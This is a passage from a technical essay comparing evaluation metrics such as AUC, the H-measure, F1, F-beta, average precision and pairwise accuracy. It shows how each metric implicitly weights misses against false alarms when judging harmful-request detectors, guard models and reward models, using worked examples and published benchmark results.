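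AUC does not change with prevalence, which people often count as an advantage, but the cost ratios it implies do. At 1 harmful request in 1,000, they are all 999 times higher than on the balanced benchmark, and about 80% of the weight falls near r = 4,000 for A and near r = 20,000 for B. At these ratios, a user would be indifferent between running the detector at 20% FPR and flagging every request, so most of the weight falls where the detector is no better than flagging everything. A team that counts a miss as 100 false alarms has a ratio far below either value.

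The size of these weights depends on the unit of cost. The table uses Hand's scale, on which a miss and a false alarm together cost 1. If a false alarm costs 1 instead, as in the examples of expected cost above, the losses at high ratios become larger and their weights shrink to compensate. Each segment's weight is then its ΔTPR. At 1 in 1,000, A would have 0.70 of its weight at r = 14, 0.10 at 1,900 and 0.20 at 4,000, while B would have 0.40 at 25, 0.56 at 340 and 0.04 at 20,000. The figure "80% of the weight" therefore holds on only one scale, though the two detectors' weights differ from each other on both. Each segment's share of the total loss is the same in any unit. About 75% of A's loss arises at r = 4,000, and about 71% of B's at r = 340.

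Real data can also produce such reversals. Hand fitted two simple models to a small set of bank customers, one using facts such as age and number of children and the other using home value, mortgage and outgoings. The second had the higher AUC, 0.591 to 0.567, but the first had the higher H-measure, 0.038 to 0.035. The H-measure is Hand's proposed replacement for AUC and applies the same set of cost weights to every classifier. Both models are weak, the differences are small, and Hand gives no margins of error, so the example shows that AUC can reverse an order on real data but not how often this happens.

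One argument for AUC is that it weights all FPRs equally for every classifier. Hand agrees that it does, but notes that, except in special cases, fixing the weights on FPR makes the weights on costs vary between classifiers, and vice versa. He would fix the weights on costs, because costs belong to the problem, whereas the user chooses the FPR. That choice is less obvious for a company that has promised to block no more than 1% of ordinary requests, since its FPR limit is also part of the problem. But such a company would compare the detectors' TPRs at 1% FPR, where A is well ahead, and would have no reason to average over FPRs up to 100%.

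### Thresholds taken from random items

Flach and colleagues accepted Hand's algebra but disputed his premise that the user always finds the best threshold. Users may never have heard of ROC curves, and a threshold that was optimal on validation data may not be optimal on new data, so an average of minimum losses is too optimistic. They proposed instead to average the loss over thresholds set by the score of a randomly chosen test item, with the cost share drawn separately and uniformly between 0 and 1. Neither the choice of item nor the distribution of cost shares depends on the classifier, and the expected loss is again a linear function of AUC.

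The reason is easiest to see from the error rates. If the chosen item is harmful, on average half of the harmful items score above it, and so do a share 1 − AUC of the harmless ones. If it is harmless, a share AUC of the harmful items score above it, and half of the harmless ones. Averaging over both cases, with each in proportion to how common it is, gives

expected TPR = prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUC,

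expected FPR = (1 − prevalence) / 2 + prevalence × (1 − AUC).

Flach and colleagues set the two costs to add up to 2, so that with equal costs the loss is the ordinary error rate. On a balanced benchmark their expected loss is then

(1 − AUC) / 2 + 1/4.

The loss is 0.317 for Detector A and 0.292 for Detector B. Even a classifier that ranked every harmful item above every harmless one would have a loss of 0.25, because a threshold chosen at random often misclassifies some items despite the perfect ranking.

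This derivation answers the charge of incoherence on its own terms, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos call it correct, but it leaves open who would set a threshold in this way. Since the threshold ignores the cost ratio, only the average costs affect the expected loss, and those averages are equal when every cost share is equally likely. Hand and Anagnostopoulos conclude that a user who knows nothing more about the costs should always use the single threshold that is best for the average costs. On the benchmark, this more than halves the loss compared with choosing thresholds at random. A's loss falls from 0.317 to 0.155, with the threshold at 1% FPR, and B's falls from 0.292 to 0.120, with the threshold at 20% FPR.

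Operators do not choose thresholds at random. Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds by minimising a weighted error, and Anthropic deliberately lowered its thresholds to make misses rarer. A customer who leaves a guard model at its default of 0.5 ignores costs but still uses one fixed threshold, so accuracy describes the result better than AUC does. Thresholds that turn out to be wrong on new data usually still fall near the intended point, rather than being spread evenly over the whole ranking. In deployment, where 999 items in 1,000 are harmless, thresholds spread that way would flag half of all traffic on average.

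The assumption about costs, however, is unnecessary. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) proved in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* that choosing thresholds at random leads to AUC under any distribution of costs, a generalisation they credit to a suggestion by Hand. The cost distribution only adds a constant that is the same for every classifier. On this reading, AUC ranks classifiers the same way whether a miss is trivial or catastrophic for the user. It is robust to disagreement about costs, but only because the threshold is chosen without regard to them.

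### The same objection without costs

One way to defend AUC would be to reject costs altogether. Many evaluators only want to know how often a classifier is right, and might think that Hand's objection does not concern them. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, rebuilt the argument with no mention of costs. They took the share of items classified correctly and averaged it over possible thresholds, again with the classifier's own score distribution as the weight. The average is

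prevalence² / 2 + (1 − prevalence)² / 2 + 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × AUC,

which again depends on the classifier only through AUC. The thresholds in this average are probabilities of harm, and there is no reason why the probability at which someone decides to act should depend on the software that estimated it.

Detectors A and B illustrate this. If their scores were calibrated on the balanced benchmark, A would output three probabilities of harm, 0.99, 0.34 and 0.20, one for each segment of its curve, and B would output 0.98, 0.75 and 0.05. Averaging over A's own scores puts half of the weight on a threshold of 0.20, while averaging over B's puts 42% on a threshold of 0.05. Blocking requests that are more than 20% likely to be harmful is a different policy from blocking those above 5%, and an operator would not change from one to the other because they switched detectors.

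Flach and colleagues reply, in effect, that choosing a random item is the same procedure for every classifier. Both descriptions are accurate, because theirs holds the rank fixed across classifiers and the other holds the probability threshold fixed. Which one matters depends on how the operator makes decisions. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) states that AUC is incoherent when an item's classification depends only on its own score and the threshold, not on other items' scores. A refusal filter usually works this way, blocking any request that looks dangerous enough, regardless of how many others do.

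The objection also does not affect AUC as a measure of ranking. AUC is the probability that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one, which means the same for every classifier, and Flach and colleagues stress that Hand never disputed this. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUC measures how well a classifier separates the two classes, but they doubt that most users need this, because a filter has to decide about each request as it arrives rather than compare a harmful request with a harmless one.

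### Six ways to set a threshold

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed a more general account from this dispute. A classifier's expected loss depends on its scores, on which costs are likely, and on how the user turns a cost ratio into a threshold, which they call a threshold-choice method. They assumed that every cost share is equally likely and asked which metric corresponds to each method.

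| How the user sets the threshold | Matching metric |
|---|---|
| The same threshold whatever the costs | Accuracy |
| A random value between the lowest and highest score | Mean absolute error |
| The cost share c, used directly as the threshold | Brier score |
| Flag a random share of the items | AUC |
| Flag a larger share the worse a miss is | AUC |
| The cheapest threshold for each cost ratio | Refinement loss on the convex hull |

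Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The Brier score averages the squares of these differences. Refinement loss is the part of the Brier score that remains after perfect recalibration.

The method can matter more than the classifier. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared a naive Bayes model, which had an AUC of 0.791, with a decision tree, which had 0.671. Their expected losses were:

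| Method | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Threshold set by the cost share | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Flagged share set by the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| Cheapest threshold for each cost ratio | 0.095 | 0.209 |

Naive Bayes ranks items better than the tree, but its scores are poor probabilities, so it performs worse when the user treats them as probabilities. A similar gap between ranking quality and calibration may explain why Qwen3Guard led LLaDA-Guard on a ranking metric and trailed it at a fixed threshold of 0.5. If so, choosing between the two guards requires knowing whether the operator will tune the threshold.

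The account also includes a second justification for AUC, and this one considers costs. In the fifth method, the user flags a share of the items equal to the miss's share of the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm, r / (1 + r). The user flags half of the items if the two errors cost the same, and three-quarters if a miss is three times as bad. If every cost share is equally likely, the expected loss is again a linear function of AUC. It is 1/6 lower than when the user flags a random share of the items, however good or bad the classifier is. This is the best case for AUC as a measure of classification, because the user responds to costs and needs only a ranking.

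The rule fails badly when harm is rare. At r = 100 it flags 99% of all traffic. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the cost to a user of Detector A is about 0.99 per request, some 25 times the minimum of 0.040 at the best threshold. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also give a version that combines costs with prevalence. For the same user, it would set A's FPR at about 0.26%, catch 18% of harmful requests and cost 0.085 per request, about twice the minimum. A user with labelled data and a rough idea of r would do better to search for the lowest-cost threshold.

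Their advice depends on what the user knows. If the costs will be known in deployment and the scores are reliable probabilities, they recommend the Brier score. If the scores are unreliable but the user can choose thresholds from a trustworthy ROC curve, they recommend refinement loss. They recommend AUC when neither the scores nor the curve is good enough. Some new misuse detectors fall into this last group because labelled attacks are scarce. However, data too sparse to locate a good threshold will also make the estimated AUC imprecise.

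By this stage the two sides disagreed about less than their papers' titles suggest. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that many people in machine learning had misread Hand as saying that AUC is flawed for every purpose, when his objection concerned only optimally chosen thresholds. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUC can be coherent, but object that in those cases it unrealistically assumes all flagging rates are equally likely.

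### An unknown review budget

That assumption comes closest to being reasonable when people review what a classifier flags. If a team can review only a fixed number of requests, whether it reads a particular one depends on how many others score higher, so the probability threshold should vary between detectors. Hand and Anagnostopoulos conclude that AUC is coherent in this setting. Flores and colleagues recommend it when decisions have a fixed quota but the quota's size is unknown or differs between deployments. When the size is known, they recommend precision or recall among the items that fit within the quota.

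The exact relation appears in Hand's 2009 paper. If the team is equally likely to review any share of the traffic from none to all of it, the average share of harmful requests it finds is

prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUC.

When 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, this is almost exactly the AUC. On average, the team would find 87% of harmful requests with Detector A and 91% with Detector B.

Giving equal weight to every share from none to all is a strong assumption, even when it is meant to express ignorance. Hand and Anagnostopoulos give the example of a disease that affects about one person in two million. Planners of a screening programme may not know how many people they can examine, but they know they will not examine 90% of the population. An evaluator who ranks screening tests by AUC gives that case as much weight as any other, usually without realising it.

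The ranking of Detectors A and B depends on this assumption. In deployment, A finds more harmful requests than B at every budget up to about 13% of traffic, and fewer at larger budgets. A service with a million requests a day would need people to read about 135,000 of them daily before B became the better choice. If the budget is uncertain, and every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, B finds more on average only when that maximum exceeds about 30% of traffic. A team that knows only that it will probably review between 0.1% and 5% of requests should prefer A despite its lower AUC.

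An automatic system can also have a budget, for instance when each flag sends the request to a slower and more expensive model for a second check. Such a system could flag perhaps 20% or 40% of traffic, far more than human reviewers can read, and B's advantage at high flagging rates then becomes useful. Even so, the operator would know the rough range of flagging rates from the price of the second model, and could compare the detectors over that range alone, as partial AUC does.

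## The cost weights inside F-scores and average precision

Papers on refusal filters often report F1 instead of AUC. F1 uses one set of yes-or-no decisions, so it gives no weight to flagging rates that nobody would use. It implies a single cost ratio rather than a range of them, but users still don't choose that ratio, because it depends on the classifier's F1.

### The cost ratio behind an F1 score

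Let TP, FP and FN stand for the shares of all items that are harmful and flagged, harmless and flagged, and harmful and missed. In these terms,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

which is the same as

1 / F1 = 1 + (FP + FN) / (2TP).

F1 therefore ranks classifiers by their errors per harmful item caught. A false alarm adds one error. A miss adds one error and reduces the number of harmful items caught by one, so it lowers F1 more than a false alarm does, unless the classifier is perfect.

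To find out how much more, suppose a classifier's F1 is at least some value t. Since TP is the prevalence minus FN, the condition F1 ≥ t becomes

(2 − t) × FN + t × FP ≤ 2 × prevalence × (1 − t).

The left side is an expected cost, with a price of 2 − t on each miss and t on each false alarm. Now let t be F*, the highest F1 that any available classifier or threshold achieves. The best one meets the limit exactly, and none gets below it, since that would mean an F1 above F*. So whatever maximises F1 also minimises expected cost at

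r = (2 − F*) / F*.

Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, prove this for any dataset and any set of classifiers, extending a 2014 conference paper. Because F* is unknown before training, they suggest training classifiers at many cost ratios and keeping the one with the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show that with calibrated scores, flagging every item whose probability of harm is at least F*/2 gives the highest F1. This threshold equals the cost share c for this r.

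| Best F1 | Implied r | Threshold on a calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39 | 0.025 |
| 0.20 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.475 |

As a classifier improves, F1 weights the two errors more equally. If a vendor raises its classifier's best F1 from 0.50 to 0.80, the implied r falls from 3 to 1.5, even though a missed attack does as much damage as before.

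*A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (Hu and Dong, 2014) concludes that F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, however rare the positives are. This conclusion rests on a linear approximation that is accurate when errors are few, because F1 and r, the weight on a miss relative to a false alarm, are then both close to 1. For a guard model with a best F1 of 0.50, the approximation understates the weight on a miss by a factor of three.

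F1 avoids one fault of AUC. By the inequality above, the classifier with the higher F1 has the lower expected cost both at the ratio implied by its own score and at the ratio implied by the other's. Under AUC, Detectors A and B each had the lower loss under the other's weights, a contradiction that F1 cannot produce. But F1's cost ratio is still wrongly set by the scores and the mix of the test set instead of the harms of the errors.

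*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery above a 10% risk, which implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm (r = 9). At that threshold, among 894 women, the model caught 414 cancers, missed 20 and raised 164 false alarms. Its F1 was 0.82, which implies an r of 1.4. The model had underestimated risk, so Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it. Every score that rewards correct probabilities improved, but F1 fell. With higher estimates, more women crossed the 10% line, so the model caught more cancers and recommended more needless operations. That exchange can be worthwhile if a missed cancer counts as much as nine false alarms, but it can still lower F1, which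 counts a missed cancer as only 1.4 false alarms.

### Why choosing β does not set the cost ratio

F-beta seems to give users control over costs. Its parameter β expresses how many times as much importance a user gives to recall as to precision. The same algebra gives

r = (1 + β² − F*) / F*,

and a threshold of F*/(1 + β²) for calibrated scores. A perfect classifier has r = β², and a worse one has a higher r. F2, a common choice for people who care more about misses, therefore starts at r = 4, not 2.

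On the balanced benchmark, Detector A has an F2 of 0.743 at 1% FPR and 0.800 at 20% FPR, while flagging every request scores 0.833. An evaluator who reports A's best F2 is therefore reporting the score for flagging every request, which doesn't depend on the detector. Detector B reaches 0.930 at 20% FPR.

A team could try to choose β to match its own r. Suppose it wants r = 100 and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. For Detector A at 1% FPR, this requires a β of about 7.7. With the same β, Detector B's best score implies an r of about 175. No single β gives both detectors the team's ratio, because F* differs between them.

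### Why the winner changes with prevalence

Neither detector changes between the benchmark and deployment, but the one with the higher F1 does:

| Share of harmful requests | Best F1 of A | Implied r | Best F1 of B | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (benchmark) | 0.819 | 1.44 | 0.889 | 1.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 (deployment) | 0.120 | 16 | 0.070 | 27 |

A's F1 is highest at 1% FPR both on the benchmark and in deployment. B's F1 is highest at 20% FPR on the benchmark but at 1% in deployment, where a 20% FPR would give it an F1 of only 0.010. The ranking of A and B switches when about a third of the items are harmful, so two fair benchmarks with different shares of harmful items could rank them differently.

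F1 also falls steeply as the positive class becomes rarer. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes a fraud detector that classifies 99% of fraudulent and 99% of legitimate transactions correctly. Its F1 would be 0.99 on a balanced test set, but 0.17 if 1 transaction in 1,000 were fraudulent.

The ranking reverses because the cost ratios F1 implies on the benchmark and in deployment fall on opposite sides of 730, the deployment ratio above which B has the lower cost. The odds of harm are 999 times higher on the benchmark, so the implied ratios there, 1.44 for A and 1.25 for B, are equivalent to about 1,440 and 1,250 in deployment. B has the lower cost at both. Calculated at the deployment prevalence, F1 implies ratios of 16 and 27, and A has the lower cost at both. A team with r = 100 should also choose A, but the deployment ranking is right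 for that team only because 100 happens to fall on the same side of 730 as 16 and 27.

There is a reason why the deployment ratios are so low. The formula for r can also be written as

r = (1 / precision − 1) + 1 / recall.

The term in brackets is the number of false alarms per catch. It is also the break-even ratio, below which flagging nothing would be better. At 1% FPR, the two terms are 14.3 and 1.4 for A, and 25 and 2.5 for B. When precision is low, F1 evaluates a detector as if a miss were barely serious enough to justify running it. For someone who runs a misuse detector because misses are very serious, the ratio is far above break-even. Readers can also use the formula to calculate F1's implied ratio from the precision and recall a paper reports.

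### F1 at a default threshold

A vendor's default threshold can decide an F1 comparison. Detector B's calibrated scores on the benchmark are 0.98, 0.75 and 0.05. At a default threshold of 0.5, B has a 20% FPR and an F1 of 0.889, ahead of A's 0.819. If the vendor had set the default at 0.9, B would rank requests the same way but have a 1% FPR and an F1 of 0.567, well behind A.

Chu and colleagues encountered this problem with Qwen3Guard, which labels prompts safe, controversial or unsafe. They scored it once with "controversial" counted as unsafe and once with it counted as safe. Counting it as unsafe gave a better F1 but about three times the false-positive rate, and they considered that version less practical where false alarms must be rare.

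Reporting the best F1 over all thresholds removes the vendor's choice of threshold. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks items by their true probabilities can reach the highest possible F1 with the right threshold. The best F1 therefore measures how well a classifier ranks items near one threshold and does not depend on calibration.

The evaluator still has to find that threshold, and Lipton and colleagues show that the search can be very unreliable when positives are rare. Their example is a classifier whose scores carry no information. Flagging everything then maximizes F1, at 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence), or 0.67 on a balanced benchmark. But in a finite sample, the highest-scoring item may be positive by luck, and flagging only that item can then look better. The chance of this doesn't shrink until the sample reaches about (1 − prevalence) / prevalence² items,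 which is almost a million at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

The best threshold also depends on the other items in the test set. Lipton and colleagues describe an item with a 10% probability of being positive. To maximise F1, the evaluator should flag it if it has the highest probability in its batch, but not if the batch is large and every other item has a probability of 50%. A refusal filter that worked this way would treat the same request differently depending on what other users had asked.

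*VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare classes, avoids default thresholds in another way. For each method, it flags a share of items equal to the prevalence, such as the top 0.17% of credit card transactions. The number of misses then equals the number of false alarms, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. Since every method flags the same number of items, the ranking of methods is the same at any cost ratio, but it applies only to that flagging rate.

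### How average precision weights false alarms

Average precision is the mean of the precision at each harmful item in the ranking. At a harmful item in position k, each harmless item above it lowers the precision by 1/k. A harmless item near the top therefore lowers average precision much more than one further down.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put this beside AUC. Take the score of each harmful item in turn as the threshold, and average over the harmful items:

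1 − AUC = average of FPR,

1 − average precision = (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / share of items flagged).

AUC counts all false alarms equally. Average precision divides by the share of items flagged, which is smallest at the top of the ranking.

Suppose a harmless item is in first place and a harmful one is in second. Swapping them raises the precision at the harmful item from 0.5 to 1. Then suppose a harmless item is in place 1,000 and the fiftieth harmful item is just below it. Swapping those two raises the precision at the harmful item by about 0.00005. AUC improves by the same amount in both cases, but average precision improves about 10,000 times as much in the first.

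Average precision can also be interpreted in terms of costs. Flagging every item at or above a threshold does more good than harm if r exceeds the number of false alarms per catch, or equivalently if the cost share c is below the precision. If c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability of this is the precision itself. Average precision is therefore the probability that flagging does more good than harm for a user with a random c, when the threshold is the score of a random harmful item. Half of these users think a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 1% think a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Few teams that run a misuse detector would describe their uncertainty about costs this way.

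Like F1, average precision ranks A and B differently as prevalence changes:

| Share of harmful requests | Average precision of A | Average precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.902 | 0.907 |
| 40% | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| 0.1% | 0.047 | 0.020 |

Average precision emphasizes the top of the ranking much more when harm is rare. On the balanced benchmark, a small cut in A's FPR counts about 1.7 times as much at the 1% point as at the 20% point, for the same range of recall. In deployment, it counts about 300 times as much. Average precision on a balanced test set therefore has only a mild form of the emphasis that people usually want from it.

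### The dispute over average precision and rare harms

Many researchers believe that average precision, or the area under the precision-recall curve that it estimates, is better than AUC whenever positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers using a language model and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

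They argue that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes the user most needs to correct, not on rarity. They recommend AUC for comparing models when the costs are unknown. They also recommend it when misses are especially harmful, because the user will then set a low threshold, and ranking mistakes among the highest scores will not matter. They recommend average precision when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

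The advice about high-cost misses does not account for prevalence. With r = 100 and 1 harmful request in 1,000, a miss has a very high cost, but the lowest-cost policy is to run A at 1% FPR, near the top of its ranking. Average precision calculated at that prevalence ranks A first, while AUC ranks B first. But average precision can also pick the wrong classifier, because at r = 2,000 it still ranks A first even though B has the lower cost.

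The concern about fairness applies when positives are more common in one group than in another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random changes to a model's ranking. Selecting by AUC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by average precision favoured the group with more positives and made the ranking within the other group worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the effect grew as the difference in prevalence increased. A guard model serving several languages could have the same problem if unsafe requests are rarer in some of them, since improvements in those languages would add little to its average precision.

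Van Calster and colleagues also reject the claim that AUC is misleading for rare events. They object that the area under the precision-recall curve mixes how well a model separates the classes with how useful its decisions are, without making any costs explicit. They recommend reporting AUC together with a separate measure of usefulness that has explicit costs.

Other researchers still prefer average precision. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting connections in networks, found that ranking the methods by precision-recall area could give a different order when the test set went from balanced to ten negatives for every positive. It recommends the metric as a first choice because it covers all thresholds. AUC does too, so the study better supports testing at a realistic prevalence than choosing this metric. *VAE-Inf* argues that AUC may barely move even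 when a model gets much better at finding rare positives. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), on industrial faults, calls precision-recall area particularly informative because precision ignores true negatives. Neither argument shows that the metric ranks models correctly for a given user.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve for users who must limit the share of their flags that are false. AUC doesn't control that share. The precision-recall area summarizes the highest precision at each level of recall, but these users need the highest recall at an acceptable precision. The paper defines a different area for that purpose. A review team that will tolerate at most nine false flags in ten has the same need and could simply compare the detectors' recall at 10% precision.

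### What guard-model benchmarks report

Many guard models return only a verdict, which limits the choice of metric. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models across eight domains, using unsafe examples and harmless rewrites of them. It reports recall, FPR and F1, and gives two reasons for avoiding the area under the precision-recall curve. Commercial filters such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail expose no scores, and nobody has shown that the token probabilities of open models are calibrated. The second reason is weaker, because the area depends only on the order of the scores. The first is the best practical argument for F1, which is easy to compute and works on any system that gives a yes-or-no verdict.

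F1 can hide large differences in safety and permissiveness, though Kang and colleagues consider it a balanced view of both. In their finance results, LlamaGuard 2 has an F1 of 64.6% and recall of 82.8%, while Bedrock Guardrail has an F1 of 64.1% and recall of 53.0%. On a single test set that was half unsafe, those figures would mean false-positive rates of about 74% for LlamaGuard 2 and 12% for Bedrock Guardrail. The published scores seem to be averages over risk categories, so the true rates will differ, but a bank choosing between these two filters would learn almost nothing from F1.

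Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, call F1 a reliable indicator of whether a guard model's judgements are correct. They tested 18 guard models on prompts, on the reasoning that language models write before answering, and on the final answers. They also define the false-positive and false-negative rates, but their main comparison uses F1. In their data, 46% of the reasoning traces are unsafe, so a rule that flagged every trace would have an F1 of 63%. Six of the 18 models score lower. F1 therefore ranks flagging every trace above using any of those six models, which Wu and colleagues probably don't intend.

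They also conclude that reasoning traces are harder to judge than prompts, partly because 14 of the 18 models have their highest F1 on prompts. But a larger share of the prompts is unsafe (57%), and F1 rises with prevalence. A guard model that caught 90% of unsafe text and flagged 15% of safe text in both would have an F1 of about 89% on the prompts and 87% on the traces. This could explain much of the gap for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which scores 88.3% on prompts and 84.3% on traces, but not the larger gaps of other models. Traces and final answers are almost equally often unsafe, so F1 comparisons between those two are more reliable.

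Chu and colleagues added FPR to precision, recall and F1 because false alarms in their own deployments had annoyed users and raised maintenance costs. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, using the probability of the guard model's first output token ("safe" or "unsafe") as its score. This metric can be computed for open models but not for filters that return only a verdict.

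Their test set has 665 prompts, of which 20% are unsafe, compared with 7.18% in the data they drew it from. They compared their guard model, TWGuard, with two versions trained on balanced data, one of which also omitted the machine-written unsafe prompts. The rates they report correspond to these counts:

| Version | Misses among 133 unsafe prompts | False alarms among 532 safe prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
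| TWGuard | 8 | 1 | 0.965 |
| Balanced training data | 5 | 5 | 0.962 |
| Balanced, no machine-written prompts | 3 | 9 | 0.956 |

The F1 scores differ by less than 0.01, but the number of false alarms varies ninefold. TWGuard has the lowest cost on the test set only if r is below 1.33, and the last version has the lowest cost if r is above 2. If the error rates stayed the same where 1 prompt in 1,000 was unsafe, those boundaries would rise to about 333 and 500. The counts are so small that a few different prompts could change the order.

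### F1 outside information retrieval

F1 was designed for information retrieval. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces it to a 1979 textbook by van Rijsbergen. A person searching a document collection wants relevant documents and few irrelevant ones among the results, and doesn't care about the millions of irrelevant documents that the search engine correctly leaves out. Researchers later applied the measure to classification in general, often only because it was common in their field.

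F1 improves on accuracy when positives are rare, since a classifier that never flags anything has an F1 of zero. The harmonic mean also prevents a classifier from making up for terrible recall with excellent precision. Both properties are useful to someone who needs a quick comparison and has only verdicts to work with.

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that F1 is "not unreasonable" for people who care about only one class, but unsuitable for most other uses. One of his main objections is that it ignores true negatives. Adding a million harmless requests that a filter never flags leaves its F1 unchanged, even though the filter now wrongly flags a smaller share of harmless requests. This matters when comparing scores from different benchmarks, but less on a single benchmark, where the number of harmless items is fixed and the number of false alarms therefore determines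 the number of true negatives. The expected cost of errors also leaves out correct decisions, so the cost ratio that F1 implies is the more serious fault.

Powers also observed that developers of language tools raised their F-scores by making the tools guess. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time. A program that always labels it a noun has 100% recall and about 90% precision for nouns, which gives an F1 of about 95%, even though it never recognises a verb. On a benchmark where most prompts are unsafe, a guard model that flags too much gets a high F1 in the same way.

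Averaging F1 over categories creates a further problem, because the F1 that a classifier can reach with no information depends on how common the category is. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels, one that applies to half of the items and another that applies to a tenth. A classifier with no information can reach an F1 of 0.67 on the common label and 0.18 on the rare one, an average of 0.42. Perfect predictions on the common label alone would raise the average to 0.59, compared with 0.84 for perfect predictions on the rare label alone.

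When they assigned subject tags to biomedical articles from a set of 26,853, the thresholds that maximised average F1 attached some very rare tags, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The model had no useful information about those tags, so attaching them to many articles was the best way to raise their F1 slightly above zero. A refusal filter with a separate threshold for each category of harm, tuned in the same way, could raise its average F1 by blocking a third of its traffic for a rare harm that it cannot detect.

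## The cost weights inside pairwise accuracy for reward models

Reward models choose between answers instead of flagging items, so their benchmarks seldom report precision or recall. They usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

### Pairwise accuracy as a restricted AUC

AUC compares every good answer in the test set with every bad one, whereas pairwise accuracy compares only answers to the same prompt. On a benchmark of 1,000 prompts with one good and one bad answer each, AUC makes a million comparisons and pairwise accuracy makes only 1,000 of them.

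The other comparisons matter if someone reuses the reward model as a filter. Suppose it gives these scores:

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both pairs are in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. Pooling the prompts gives four comparisons between a good answer and a bad one. In one of them, the good answer to prompt 2 scores below the bad answer to prompt 1, so AUC is 75%. If a filter blocks low-scoring answers, no single threshold separates the good answers from the bad ones. At a threshold of 4.5, the filter blocks both bad answers but also a good one, and at 0.5 it lets through both good answers but also a bad one.

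Ordinary training does not prevent this, because an offset shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out of the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, prove the equivalent result for a model that predicts whether a given language model will solve a given problem, where the offset belongs to the language model instead of the prompt. Because they also needed usable probabilities, they combined the ranking loss with cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, which penalises probabilities that are too high or too low overall. A team that wants one reward model both to rank and to filter answers probably needs a similar addition.

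The cost ratios that Hand found in AUC come from thresholds, so they don't apply to a choice between two answers. Pairwise accuracy has two other hidden weightings. It counts every reversed pair equally, however harmful the wrongly preferred answer is. On safety benchmarks, the numbers of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer also set a cost ratio between errors on the two.

### Every reversed pair counts the same

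Pairwise accuracy counts one error whether a reward model scores a slightly clumsy answer above a good one or scores instructions for making a poison above a refusal. Regret, the value of the best available answer minus the value of the answer chosen, is larger in the second case.

Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs the worse answer does 1 unit more harm than the better one, and in the other ten it does 100 units more. Reward model X reverses ten of the mild pairs, and reward model Y reverses five of the severe ones. Y has the higher accuracy, 95% to 90%, but its total regret is 500 units, against 10 for X. The two measures agree only if all the differences in harm are the same size. If every difference were 1 unit, average regret would equal 1 minus pairwise accuracy.

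Another mismatch arises in best-of-N selection, where a system generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Take four answers worth 10, 9, 1 and 0. A reward model that swaps the top two ranks five of the six pairs correctly and has a regret of 1. Another model puts the best answer first and reverses the other three. It ranks only three pairs correctly but has zero regret, because the order of the discarded answers doesn't affect the user.

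The best-of-four format in RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, is closer to this use because an item counts as right only if the reward model scores the correct answer highest. A reward model that scores the correct answer above each of the three wrong answers 80% of the time could have a best-of-four accuracy anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts. The format still treats narrowly preferring a nearly acceptable answer the same as preferring a terrible one.

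RewardBench 2 does use the size of reward differences in its "Ties" questions, which have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A model's score on these questions depends partly on whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The safety questions are not scored this way.

### The mix of prompts as a cost ratio

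In many safety items, one answer is a refusal and the other complies with the request. If the prompt is harmful, a reward model that prefers the compliant answer makes a miss. If the prompt is harmless, one that prefers the refusal makes a false alarm. With FNR for the share of harmful prompts on which it makes a miss, the number of errors on the benchmark is

n refuse × FNR + n answer × FPR,

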